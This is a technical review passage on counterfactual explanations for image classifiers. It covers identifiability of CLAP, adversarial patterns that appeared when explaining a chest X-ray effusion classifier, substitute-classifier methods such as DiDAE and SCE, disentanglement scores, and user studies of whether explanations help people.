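According to the theorem, with unlimited data and no noise, CLAP recovers the core features up to reordering and scaling, and predicts the labels as well as possible. The user doesn't need to know the number of features, as long as the model has enough latents. The key condition is that some change of label alters the variance of every core feature, each by a different factor.

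For example, suppose two features each have variance 1 in healthy patients, but variances 4 and 9 in sick patients. A 45-degree rotation keeps the features independent among healthy patients. Among sick patients, the rotated features have a covariance of magnitude (9 − 4) / 2 = 2.5, so they are no longer independent. The labels therefore rule out this rotation, which unlabelled data could not do.

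However, the proof relies on the false claim that any continuous, one-to-one map that turns normal distributions into normal distributions must be linear. The turning shape provides a counterexample, since the map from (c, s) to (c, R(kc)s) is nonlinear but leaves the distribution unchanged.

The gap matters when there are only two classes. In the example with healthy and sick patients, suppose both features average zero in each class. The ratio between the two classes' probability densities is then constant along a set of ellipses. Moving points along these ellipses at suitable speeds leaves both distributions unchanged. The resulting coordinates meet all the theorem's conditions but mix the two features. A third class with suitably different variances prevents this, because its density ratios are constant along different curves.

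In line with this, Taeb and colleagues found that CLAP recovered the features less well from only one label. With several labels, each latent visibly controlled one intended feature on three sets of artificial images, and the classifier was more than 99% accurate. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP was 90.3% accurate and appeared to separate heart shape from lung shape, while a rival method changed both together. Nobody knows the true features of the X-rays, so this separation was judged by eye.

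CLAP can't explain a classifier that someone else has trained. Replacing the disease labels with such a classifier's outputs would usually break the assumption that the core features are independent within each class. When features jointly determine an output, they depend on each other among images that share that output, as in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' auction example.

### Comparing repeated training runs

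When no theorem applies, a user can train the model several times and check whether the latents agree. Martinsson did this for the sorted sets of 400 values, using the 20 autoencoders of each type from the main experiment. The autoencoders had learned from different datasets, so Martinsson gave them the same new data and compared their latents in all 190 pairs.

The comparison used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sums of one model's latents that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. A value of 1 means the two sets of latents are the same up to linear mixing.

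| Type of autoencoder | Mean canonical correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No conditional variable | 0.820 | 0.075 |
| Conditional, reconstruction only | 0.824 | 0.066 |
| Conditional, with consistency training | 0.937 | 0.059 |

Adding the conditional variable alone made almost no difference, while consistency training made the latents considerably more alike. One possible reason is that the latents then mainly encode the spread, which leaves the models fewer ways to differ.

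Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than identifiability. Canonical correlation is unaffected by linear mixing, so it can't show whether each latent represents one factor. It would detect the turning shape only if the rate of turning differed between runs. Two models whose rates differed by one radian per unit of colour would have a canonical correlation of 0.61, but two models with the same rate would have a correlation of 1 even though both gave misleading counterfactuals. The test data also had only one main factor besides the mean, which limited how much of this turning could occur. Martinsson expects lower agreement on more complex data.

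## Whether changing the output shows what the classifier uses

A decoder can produce any classifier output the user requests and still reveal nothing about the classifier's reasons. The turning shape at least gave objects that could exist. Suppose instead that each object has a colour c, a single shape number s and a third coordinate t, which is always 0 in the data. The classifier returns

f(c, s, t) = c + 10t.

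On real data, the output is simply the colour. Now let z store both colour and shape, and let the decoder leave them alone:

g(z, ỹ) = (c, s, (ỹ − c) / 10).

When the request equals the original output, t is 0 and the reconstruction is exact. For any other request ỹ, the classifier returns c + (ỹ − c) = ỹ. The reconstruction and consistency losses are therefore both zero, even though the decoder never changes the colour, which is the only thing that affects the output on real data. Moving the output from −1 to 1 takes t = 0.2.

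The classifier's training did not determine the number 10. Since t was always 0, any other number would have given the same outputs on every training example.

Requiring small changes ruled out the turning shape, but it makes this problem worse. An accurate counterfactual would move the colour by 2, ten times as far as the decoder moves t. The smallest change that works moves t by 0.198 and the colour by only 0.02. A decoder that always makes this smallest change also meets the condition that ỹ and z have perpendicular effects. The argument for that condition assumed that counterfactuals are possible data points, but these counterfactuals are not.

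Two other standards do catch the problem. A data-fidelity term penalises generated objects with nonzero t, though the penalty may be small when t is small. A probe would also find the colour in z. If z held no information about the output, perfect reconstruction would force the decoder to return t = 0 for every request.

Images leave far more room for such a coordinate. A 320 by 320 X-ray has 102,400 pixels, and real X-rays vary in only a small fraction of the ways those pixels could.

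### A pattern on the chest X-rays

Martinsson encountered this with CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays labelled for lung diseases. The classifier's task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the layers that line the lungs, which usually appears as a lighter area at the base of the lungs. Because the fluid shifts when the patient changes position, Martinsson kept only frontal images taken in one position, about 52% of which were labelled as showing effusion. The classifier's AUC was 0.839, so it gave a random X-ray with the label a higher score than a random one without it 83.9% of the time.

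Three autoencoders, each with 256 latents, gave these results on test images:

| Measure | No conditional variable | Conditional, reconstruction only | Conditional, with consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 1.69 | 1.73 | 3.84 |
| Consistency loss | – | 101.4 | 0.297 |
| Consistency R² | – | −1.41 | 0.993 |
| Probe's R² for the classifier's output | 0.465 | 0.480 | 0.514 |

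Without consistency training, the decoder produced the same X-ray whether the conditional variable was 0 or 1. With consistency training, the classifier's output followed the variable almost perfectly, but the change in the image didn't look like fluid. The decoder added one set of marks to the original X-ray for 1 and another for 0. When Martinsson averaged the difference between the two versions over 1,000 images, the same marks stood out, so the decoder was adding nearly the same adversarial pattern to every X-ray.

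This pattern satisfies half of the definition of functional disentanglement better than a real explanation would, because its effect on the image hardly depends on the latents, whereas fluid would have to follow the outline of each patient's lungs. The pattern fails only the other half, which requires the effect to be interpretable, and the consistency score doesn't measure interpretability.

The probe results resemble the example with t. The latents still held about as much information about the output as those of an autoencoder with no conditional variable, so the decoder could redraw the original lungs from z and use the pattern to change the classifier's output. Unlike in the example, the pattern increased the reconstruction loss, which more than doubled because the marks also appeared when the requested output matched the original.

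### Changing the loss

Martinsson tried to remove the pattern by changing the weights of the two losses, and then by adding a perceptual loss. This loss compares two images by the features a pre-trained image classifier computes from them. Differences in these features match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

| Training | Reconstruction loss | Consistency R² | Probe's R² |
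|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.84 | 0.993 | 0.514 |
| Consistency weighted twice as heavily | 4.23 | 0.997 | 0.528 |
| Reconstruction weighted twice as heavily | 2.71 | 0.993 | 0.508 |
| With perceptual loss | 3.68 | 0.990 | 0.554 |

All three versions still produced a pattern. It was fainter when reconstruction had more weight, and the perceptual loss gave clearer X-rays.

One likely reason for the failure is that the perceptual loss, like the reconstruction loss, applies only to the image decoded with the classifier's original output. Both losses can discourage marks that also appear in ordinary reconstructions, but neither penalizes a counterfactual for not looking like an X-ray.

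### Explaining a second classifier

The remedy that worked best was to change the autoencoder's latents instead of changing pixels directly. Martinsson froze the autoencoder that had no conditional variable and trained a second classifier to detect effusion from its 256 latents. Another network received the latents and a requested output and returned new latents, which the frozen decoder turned into an X-ray. One version of this network was a conditional autoencoder, and the other was a residual model that computed a change to add to the original latents.

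The results looked much more like an explanation. With a request of 0, white areas disappeared from the lungs and the region outside the lungs became lighter. Martinsson took the lightening as a sign that the classifier uses the contrast between the lungs and the region outside them. Both versions produced almost the same average change.

A frozen decoder makes this kind of result more likely, because it learned only to reconstruct real X-rays and may be unable to produce arbitrary patterns. But findings about the second classifier may not apply to the first. The second learned from the diagnoses in the dataset rather than from the first classifier's outputs, and its AUC was only 0.776. Martinsson acknowledges that two classifiers trained for the same task can rely on different signs. The consistency loss also used the second classifier's response to the new latents, so it does not measure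 how the original classifier would respond to the decoded X-rays.

The reconstruction loss also rose, to 71.7 for the conditional autoencoder and 61.4 for the residual model, about 40 times that of the autoencoder they were built on. Some of the visible change may therefore come from poor reconstruction.

Martinsson tried twice to return to the original classifier while still editing latents. The first attempt was to train the autoencoder and the residual model together. The second was to keep the autoencoder frozen and train the residual model with losses computed on the decoded images.

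| Model | Classifier in the loss | Consistency R² | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional autoencoder on latents | Second | 0.842 | White areas in the lungs |
| Residual model on latents | Second | 0.799 | White areas in the lungs |
| Autoencoder and residual model together | Original | 0.990 | Almost none |
| Residual model with losses on images | Original | −0.179 | Whole lungs fill or empty |

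The first attempt controlled the original classifier's output without visibly changing the image. Since that output depends only on the image, the images for different requests must have differed, and the most likely explanation is a pattern too faint to see. The decoder could have learned such a pattern because it was allowed to change during training. The second attempt produced a medically plausible change that didn't control the classifier, so it can't show what the classifier uses.

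These are single training runs, and most were short. The conditional autoencoders for images were trained for only six passes through the data, and their losses had not levelled off. Martinsson suggests training the last model for longer, although its loss on validation images did not improve in the final two passes.

No radiologist reviewed the images either, and Martinsson has no medical training. Over 99% of the X-rays labeled with effusion were also labeled with both lung opacity and atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The white areas could show any of these, and a layperson can't tell which.

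### Other uses of substitute classifiers

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, also trained classifiers on latents, and they offer a reason why this gives better counterfactuals. A region of images that resemble no digit lies between the handwritten 5s and 1s. A classifier trained on images can place a steep boundary anywhere in that region, because no training example falls there. A variational autoencoder compresses the region into a thin layer of its latent space, so a search through the latents crosses it in a short step. The image-trained classifier's probability of "1" then jumps to nearly 1 and the search stops, often at an image that isn't a 1.

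In one example, REVISE turned a 5 into an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labelled "1". The outputs of classifiers trained on the latents changed more gradually, and averaging the losses of many such classifiers made the search even more stable. The resulting digits looked more convincing, but the evidence is mainly selected examples, and on faces the 2022 results were similar to those of REVISE.

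Clarity avoids the mismatch in Martinsson's remedy by explaining only its own classifiers. Theobald and colleagues state that it can't be used to inspect an external one. This approach loses some accuracy on handwritten digits. The 2022 version reached 96%, compared with about 99% for classifiers trained on images, and the version that Theobald and colleagues published in 2024 narrowed the gap to 98% against 99%. That loss may be acceptable to someone who is free to choose the classifier, but the method doesn't help a hospital that already has one.

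A substitute can also imitate the original. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) criticise methods that search for counterfactuals with the classifier's gradients. They argue that such searches are slow, often produce adversarial noise instead of meaningful changes, and tend to alter several attributes at once. Their own method, DiDAE, uses a foundation model, a large pre-trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers e, called an embedding. It works as follows:

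1. Fit a linear probe, with weights w, that predicts the classifier's output from e. A positive score w · e means one class and a negative score the other.
2. Choose a direction v in the embedding space that should correspond to one attribute, such as hair colour. The directions come from labelled attributes or from the main ways in which the embeddings vary.
3. Add −2 (w · e) / (w · v) times v to the embedding, which reverses the sign of the probe's score.
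4. Turn the new embedding into an image with a diffusion decoder.

No step needs the classifier's gradients, so the decoder can't learn a pattern that exploits them. However, the edit is designed to change the probe's output, and the classifier may not respond in the same way. If the probe hardly uses direction v, the third step makes a very large change, which can give an embedding unlike that of any real image.

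*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026, an extended version from October) addresses the second problem by moving each attribute no further than its most extreme value in a set of real images. In the example with t, this rule would prevent any movement along t, since real objects never differ in it. But the rule limits each direction separately, so the full embedding can still be unusual.

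### Testing the decoded image on another classifier

Keeping a counterfactual close to real data may not be enough to show what the classifier uses. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a classifier's output can have small, accidental fluctuations even among realistic images. A search for the smallest change that switches the class can exploit these fluctuations and miss the features that matter more generally. They therefore require a counterfactual to be plausible and to change the output robustly.

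To test this, they train a copy of the classifier from different starting weights to imitate its outputs, and show it the same counterfactual. In the example with t, if the copy happened to learn −4 where the original has 10, setting t to 0.2 would move the original's output from −1 to 1 but the copy's from −1 to −1.8. A change in colour would move both to 1.

One experiment used photographs of faces in which a small copyright tag tended to appear with smiles. DiME, which searches using gradients through a diffusion model, changed the classifier's output in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those images also changed the copy's output. The researchers' own method, SCE, searches using the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier and stops only when the original classifier's output changes. It changed that output in 94% of cases, and all of those images also changed the copy's output.

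Both DiDAE papers use a similar test. The table gives the share of attempts that changed the outputs of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. In the "Square" data, the brightness of a small square determines the class, but the background brightness nearly always agrees with it during training. In the face data, hair colour determines the class, and gender is correlated with it in the same way. All the methods except DiDAE use gradients.

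| Method | Square, January | Faces, January | Square, October | Faces, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 19.5% |
| ACE | 0% | 26.5% | 1.2% | 25.0% |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| SCE | 36.0% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 96.5% |
| DiDAE | 17.5% | 42.0% | 81.9% | 58.9% |

The results support the criticism of the three older gradient methods, but SCE, which also uses gradients, beats DiDAE in every column, so gradients by themselves are evidently not the problem. DiDAE's clearest advantage is speed. In January it produced about 64 counterfactuals per second on the Square data, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

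Bender and colleagues acknowledge in the October paper that adversarial patterns can pass the test if they work on many classifiers. The X-ray pattern worked on nearly every patient, but nobody has tested whether it would also work on another classifier. Bender and colleagues suspect that part of SCE's high score on faces comes from masks and textures of this kind. When they used each method's counterfactuals to retrain the classifier to rely less on gender, DiDAE removed 35.5% of the remaining error and SCE 23.4%, although the SCE figure comes from a single run.

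The October paper also shows that a substitute can mislead if its results aren't checked on the real classifier. The researchers filtered the training images so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat" rather than "lifeboat", then looked for the directions the resulting classifier used. Moving the embedding along the "water jet" direction changed the substitute's output for 444 images. After decoding, 109 of those images changed the real classifier's output, and in 92 of these the attribute had also changed as intended. Another direction, which an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire", changed the substitute's output for 309 images, but only 4 passed both checks. Judged by the substitute alone, this direction would have ranked as the second most important reason.

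The same check would have been cheap for the X-rays, since it only requires running the original classifier on the decoded images.

### Restricting where the image can change

Another approach is to limit the edit rather than replace the classifier. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) describes a two-stage search. The first stage changes an autoencoder's latents until the classifier's output changes, adding up the gradients as it goes to find which parts of the latents mattered most. The second stage starts again and changes only those parts. The original classifier guides both stages.

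The researchers compared this with editing pixels directly on 100 images of zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). A lower Fréchet inception distance means more realistic images.

| What the search changes | Changed to the requested class | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, anywhere | 99% | 82.7 |
| Pixels, within a mask | 95% | 26.8 |
| Latents, anywhere | 100% | 70.1 |
| Latents, within the mask from the first stage | 99% | 48.6 |

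Masked pixel edits are the most realistic by this measure. However, the paper reports that pixel edits caused more artefacts and had no recognisable meaning, while latent edits produced more meaningful changes, such as stripes. A faint pattern leaves an image close to the original, so an edit can score well on realism without explaining anything about the classifier.

The high success rate for latents suggests that editing latents can work with an original classifier, and that Martinsson's last attempt may have failed because of its particular autoencoder or training. It does not establish this, because this method searches separately for each image, for up to 500 steps, while Martinsson's network had to produce each counterfactual in a single pass. A mask also has the same limit as a heat map. It can restrict the change to a zebra's flank, for example, but the classifier could still be responding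 to a faint texture there instead of the stripes.

### Whether an adversarial pattern is an explanation

All of these remedies assume that an adversarial pattern is a failure. The mathematics gives no reason to think so. As Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out, both can come from minimising the same quantity:

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), ỹ),

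where d measures the change to the input and d′ the distance from the requested output. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which common methods for producing the two are equivalent. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that the difference lies in meaning: a person can interpret one change and not the other.

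There is a good case that the X-ray pattern explains something. Adding it changes the classifier's output, so it is causally relevant. Martinsson accepts that it reveals a true weakness, and a hospital worried about tampering would want to know about it. A method that could show only changes a doctor recognises would miss this weakness.

Several researchers have proposed ways to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. Freiesleben says an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) requires a counterfactual to be realistic and its changes to be visible and understandable. Theobald and colleagues go further and require a counterfactual to be a believable member of the requested class.

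That last requirement would exclude some of the most useful explanations. For the classifier that relies on a hospital's printed marker, adding the marker to a healthy patient's X-ray changes the output to "fluid". The patient is still healthy, so the image is misclassified and isn't a believable example of disease. Yet this is the counterfactual the hospital most needs to see. Bender and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a crude image that reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't.

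A better criterion is whether the feature affects the classifier's output on ordinary images. The marker does, because some real X-rays have it and others don't. In the example with t, the pattern explains none of the variation in the output on real data. Replacing 10 with −10 in the classifier would reverse the decoder's pattern without changing the output for any real object.

But a pattern that means nothing to people may still affect the classifier's output on ordinary images. Freiesleben describes a 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exploit features that predict the class in the training data but that people don't use. Suppose t varied in real data, independently of colour, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The term 10t would then have a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for colour, and would account for 20% of the variation in the classifier's output.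 The decoder's change of 0.2 would exaggerate something the classifier really uses.

Martinsson's results don't show which case applies to the X-rays. To find out, one could measure how much of the pattern ordinary X-rays contain, remove it and run the original classifier again. If the outputs hardly changed, the pattern would be a weakness that rarely matters in practice. Large changes would mean that the classifier uses the pattern to classify ordinary X-rays, even though no doctor could make sense of it.

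## Measuring the separation and testing whether it helps people

Looking at decoded images revealed the pattern on the X-rays, but inspection is slow and its results depend on who is looking. Standard disentanglement scores could replace it with a number. These scores compare a model's latents with the factors that generated the data, so they work only when those factors are known, and they don't use the classifier.

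### The usual scores

Martinsson names three well-known proposals:

- **Mutual information gap.** For each factor, find the two latents with the most information about it and subtract the smaller amount from the larger. Dividing by the factor's entropy gives a value from 0 to 1, and the score is the average over all factors.
- **Separated attribute predictability.** This also compares the two best latents for each factor, but by how accurately each predicts the factor on its own.
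- **Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.** A regression model predicts each factor from all the latents together, and the scores depend on how much it relies on each latent. Disentanglement is high when each latent matters for only one factor. Completeness is high when each factor depends on only one latent. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

The disentanglement score for latent i is

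Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the latent's importance that belongs to factor j, and the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. With two factors, a latent that is 90% about colour and 10% about shape scores 0.53, and an even mix scores 0.

Suppose that images vary independently in colour, shape and size, and that a classifier uses only colour. In model A, one latent controls colour, while the other two mix shape and size through a 45-degree rotation. In model B, one latent controls shape, and the other two mix colour and size in the same way. Each mixed latent accounts for half the variance in each of its two factors, so it scores 1 − log₃ 2, or 0.37. The average over the three latents is 0.58 for both models.

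| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information gap | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Separated attribute predictability | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Disentanglement | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Latents that change the classifier's output | One, which changes only colour | Two, which also change size |

Model A is ideal for explaining this classifier and model B is poor, but each of the three scores is the same for both models. If the classifier used shape instead, model B would be ideal, and the scores still wouldn't change. Information flow to the classifier's output would distinguish the models, because in model A it comes from a single latent.

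### Two models that the score barely separates

In an appendix to the thesis, Martinsson calculated disentanglement and completeness for the conditional autoencoders trained on sorted sets of values, using the mean and variance as the known factors. The scores are averages over 20 datasets.

| Score | Reconstruction only | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement of the conditional variable | 0.963 | 0.954 |
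| Disentanglement of the other latents | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Completeness for the mean | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Completeness for the variance | 0.963 | 0.953 |

By the formula above, a score of 0.963 means that about 0.4% of the conditional variable's importance belongs to the variance, and 0.954 means about 0.5%. This difference is smaller than the variation between datasets, yet a probe recovered the output almost perfectly from the latents of one type of model and hardly at all from those of the other.

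Martinsson suggests that consistency training may not improve disentanglement in this sense. I think the score simply can't detect the improvement.

The regression model receives the conditional variable and the other latents together. The conditional variable is already an excellent estimate of the mean, so the regression can predict the mean without using a second copy in z. The completeness scores are consistent with this explanation, since they show that the regression relied almost entirely on one source for the mean, even when z held a nearly complete copy.

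Scores that test each latent alone would probably have done better, since single latents also predicted the output far less well after consistency training. But these scores also require knowing the true factors, here the mean and variance, and nobody has a list of the true factors for a chest X-ray.

### Newer scores

In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) derive scores from logical definitions by replacing each part of a definition with a quantity that is zero when the statement is true. For example, "equal" becomes a distance, and "for all" becomes an average or a maximum.

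Suppose an encoder gives a pair of numbers for each combination of two colours and two shapes:

| | Shape 0 | Shape 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour 0 | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Colour 1 | (5, 6) | (7, 8) |

In a modular encoder, the first number would depend only on colour and the second only on shape. Here, changing the shape moves the first number from 1 to 3 or from 5 to 7, a variance of 1 in each case. Changing the colour moves the second number from 2 to 6 or from 4 to 8, a variance of 4 in each case. In a modular encoder, all of these variances would be zero.

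Zhang and Sugiyama compared their scores with older ones on ten artificial encoders. One encoder, "duplicate", keeps all the information but isn't modular. It got a perfect 1 on both the mutual information gap and the older disentanglement score, but between 0.06 and 0.67 on the five new modularity scores. Modularity scores like these should therefore detect the extra copy of the mean in Martinsson's latents. However, they still need known factors and, like the definitions behind them, apply only to the encoder.

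Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, offer a score that needs no known factors. Their framework, bfVAE, combines several variational autoencoders designed for disentanglement. To measure separation, the computer varies one latent at a time and records how much each feature of the decoded data changes. This gives each latent a profile across the features. For two latents with profiles a and b, the separation is

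Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ),

which is 1 if they change different features and 0 if their profiles are identical. The full index combines all pairs, and it falls if many features have no strong link to any latent or if a few latents do most of the work.

For bfVAE, the index was 0.89 and 0.91 on two artificial tabular datasets, but only 0.18 on handwritten digits and 0.12 on faces. Latents that change the same pixels lower the index even if each controls exactly one factor, so the low scores on images don't necessarily mean poor separation.

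Lang, Rahman and Liu report that the index rises and falls with older scores, but in their results for one artificial table, the index and an older score put two of the models in opposite orders. The models had indices of 0.37 and 0.63, but scored 0.90 and 0.84 on the older measure.

The index doesn't involve a classifier, but varying one input at a time could still help explain one. The researchers trained a conditional model on white wines and their quality ratings, then varied the rating. Alcohol changed most, with a variance of 0.54, followed by density at 0.25. If a classifier's output replaced the rating, the same procedure would show which features a counterfactual changes, but not which ones the classifier uses. Density tends to fall as alcohol rises, so a realistic counterfactual would change both even if the classifier used only one.

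### Whether people can use separate latents

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could operate a generative model. Participants saw two examples and had to adjust sliders, one for each latent, until one example matched the other. They could skip a task after trying for 30 seconds.

One dataset contained simple shapes that varied in size, rotation and position, and another contained curves made from a straight line and a wave. For each dataset, 15 people tried three models, including a reference model with one slider per true factor.

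| Data | Model | Disentanglement score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% |
| Shapes | Reference model | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% |
| Curves | Reference model | 1.00 | 83% |

The standard score therefore tracks something people can use, although three models per dataset is a small sample. Even with perfect disentanglement, participants failed to complete a quarter of the tasks with shapes.

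Another 105 people worked with handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. They completed 38% of tasks with a plain autoencoder and 73% with a model trained on digit labels, which had a separate control for the digit. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none of the seven tasks. With ten latents, they kept 88% of participants for the label-trained model and 42% for the plain autoencoder, so the results probably understate the difference between the two models.

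The choice of task strongly affected the results. In a simpler version, people saw example images and guessed whether a hidden latent was low, medium or high. On the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder but 65% with the reference model. Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures without trying to understand the latents. Some true factors were also hard to judge by eye, since a wave looks almost the same at the lowest and highest values of its phase.

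Someone can master the sliders, and so understand the generator, without knowing anything about a classifier. The user study in *Explaining in Style* comes closer to testing whether people understand a classifier, because StylEx selects style coordinates that affect the classifier's output. Participants watched two animations of the same attribute changing in different images, then chose which of two further animations showed that attribute. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants described single coordinates in up to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier.

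This test does not measure how much an attribute affects the classifier. On leaf images, people recognised attributes found by an older method of selecting coordinates 91% of the time, almost the same rate as for StylEx. But altering up to ten of those attributes changed the classifier's output for only 15% of images, compared with 91% for StylEx.

### Whether people learn what the classifier uses

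Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked people which attributes a classifier used. They generated pictures of two kinds of animal made of blocks, which differed in leg position. In the training images, the animal's colour and block shape also gave clues to its kind, while the background and posture did not. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the classifier relied mostly on the legs, then on colour, and less on block shape.

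The researchers assigned 240 people to one of three types of explanation. One group saw counterfactuals in rows along which the classifier's score gradually changed. Another saw "concepts", sets of images with highlighted regions that the method had found inside the network. The third saw only a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

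| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Image grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals helped people find the two most important attributes, but their overall advantage over the plain grid was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals also made people worse at judging whether the background mattered. They changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one participants said they noticed the change in the background, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. This is good evidence that incomplete separation can mislead people in practice, even when an irrelevant feature changes only slightly.

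The size of a visible change also did not reliably indicate its importance to the classifier. Block shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals (0.624 against 0.440), although the classifier relied more on colour. Block shape was closely tied to leg position in the training images, so the generator may have changed the two together.

Sixt and colleagues didn't test whether separate controls help, because their counterfactuals changed all the relevant attributes at once and no group saw one attribute change at a time. *Explaining in Style* had separate controls, but participants weren't asked what the classifier used.

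*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) describes a study that measured people's understanding of relevant and irrelevant features separately. Different groups saw counterfactuals, "alterfactuals", both or neither. An alterfactual changes the irrelevant features as much as possible and leaves the relevant ones alone, which in terms of the latents means changing z while keeping α fixed. For a classifier of correctly and incorrectly worn face masks, everything but the mask changes.

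### Asking a language model what a latent does

User studies are slow, and a model may have hundreds of latents. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, used language models that accept images to write the descriptions instead. For an autoencoder, the method works as follows:

1. Change one latent from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5, keep the others fixed, and decode each step.
2. Show the images to the language model and ask for the pattern of change in one sentence. The prompt also states what the generator's design implies, for example that two rows of images show the same change despite other differences.
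3. Collect several answers and measure how similar they are. If they agree closely enough, keep the one most like the rest. Otherwise, return "No clear explanation".

The researchers compared the results with descriptions by three people, using text-similarity measures. For faces from an autoencoder designed for disentanglement, a word-overlap score rose from 37 to 56 out of 100 when GPT-4o used the full method instead of a simple question. Most of the improvement across models came from the extra information in the prompt.

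That information is also a weakness if the goal is to test separation. Telling the language model that two rows show the same change assumes that the latent is disentangled, and may lead it to describe a common pattern where there isn't one. The similarity scores measure agreement about what changes in the images, but a description such as "adds glasses" can be accurate even if the latent has no effect on the classifier. More capable language models than those of 2024 would probably write better descriptions, but these still wouldn't show whether a latent affects the classifier unless the models were also given the classifier's outputs.

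Later work applies language models to related tasks. To find biases in datasets, *ConceptScope* (2025) uses them to name the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few active latents out of thousands. It kept only 3,103 latents, about 10%, after removing those that were uninformative or mixed several concepts. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) has a language model explain why a vision model is unreliable on an image, both with and without a counterfactual. Comparing the two explanations is closer to what a test of explanations needs, because it can show what the counterfactual adds.

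### What a decisive test would need

The classifier's reasons have to be known in advance. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that it can be hard to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier, what the generator learned about normal images, or a side effect of the search. If the classifier's reasons are unknown, nobody can check which of these a participant has learned about. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used classifiers with planted reasons, but their five criteria are computed and don't measure what people learn.

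Researchers could train several classifiers on the same kind of images, with one using colour, another shape and another both, so that participants couldn't tell from the images alone which features a classifier uses. One group would see counterfactuals from a generator with well-separated latents, and a second would see counterfactuals from a generator with similar image quality but poorly separated latents. A third group would see only ordinary images sorted by the classifier's output, since that simple method did well in the study by Sixt and colleagues.

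Participants would then predict the classifier's output on new images, as in Colin and colleagues' study of heat maps. This task avoids having to mark attributes as relevant or irrelevant, a distinction that can be unclear. In the animal pictures, changing the block shape reversed the classification in 3.9% of cases, and bending the animal's body reversed it in 3.6%, even though posture counted as irrelevant. Of the two changes, only the change in block shape moved the score in a consistent direction.

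The choice of new images matters as much as the task. Suppose that 90% of red objects are circles, 90% of blue objects are squares, and the classifier uses only colour. Someone who wrongly believes that it uses shape will still predict 90% of ordinary cases correctly, but will be wrong on every red square and blue circle. A test that includes many of these rarer combinations would show whether the explanation had helped participants distinguish the role of colour from that of shape.

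Researchers could also run the same test on programs, which would make it practical to compare many generators. They could show a language model the counterfactuals and then have it predict the classifier's output. They could also use a small network, but it might learn from faint adversarial patterns that no person would notice, so a program's high score wouldn't establish that the explanation helps people. Human studies of this kind needn't be expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one method with their image grid would cost about £1,400, and they released their image generator and study materials.
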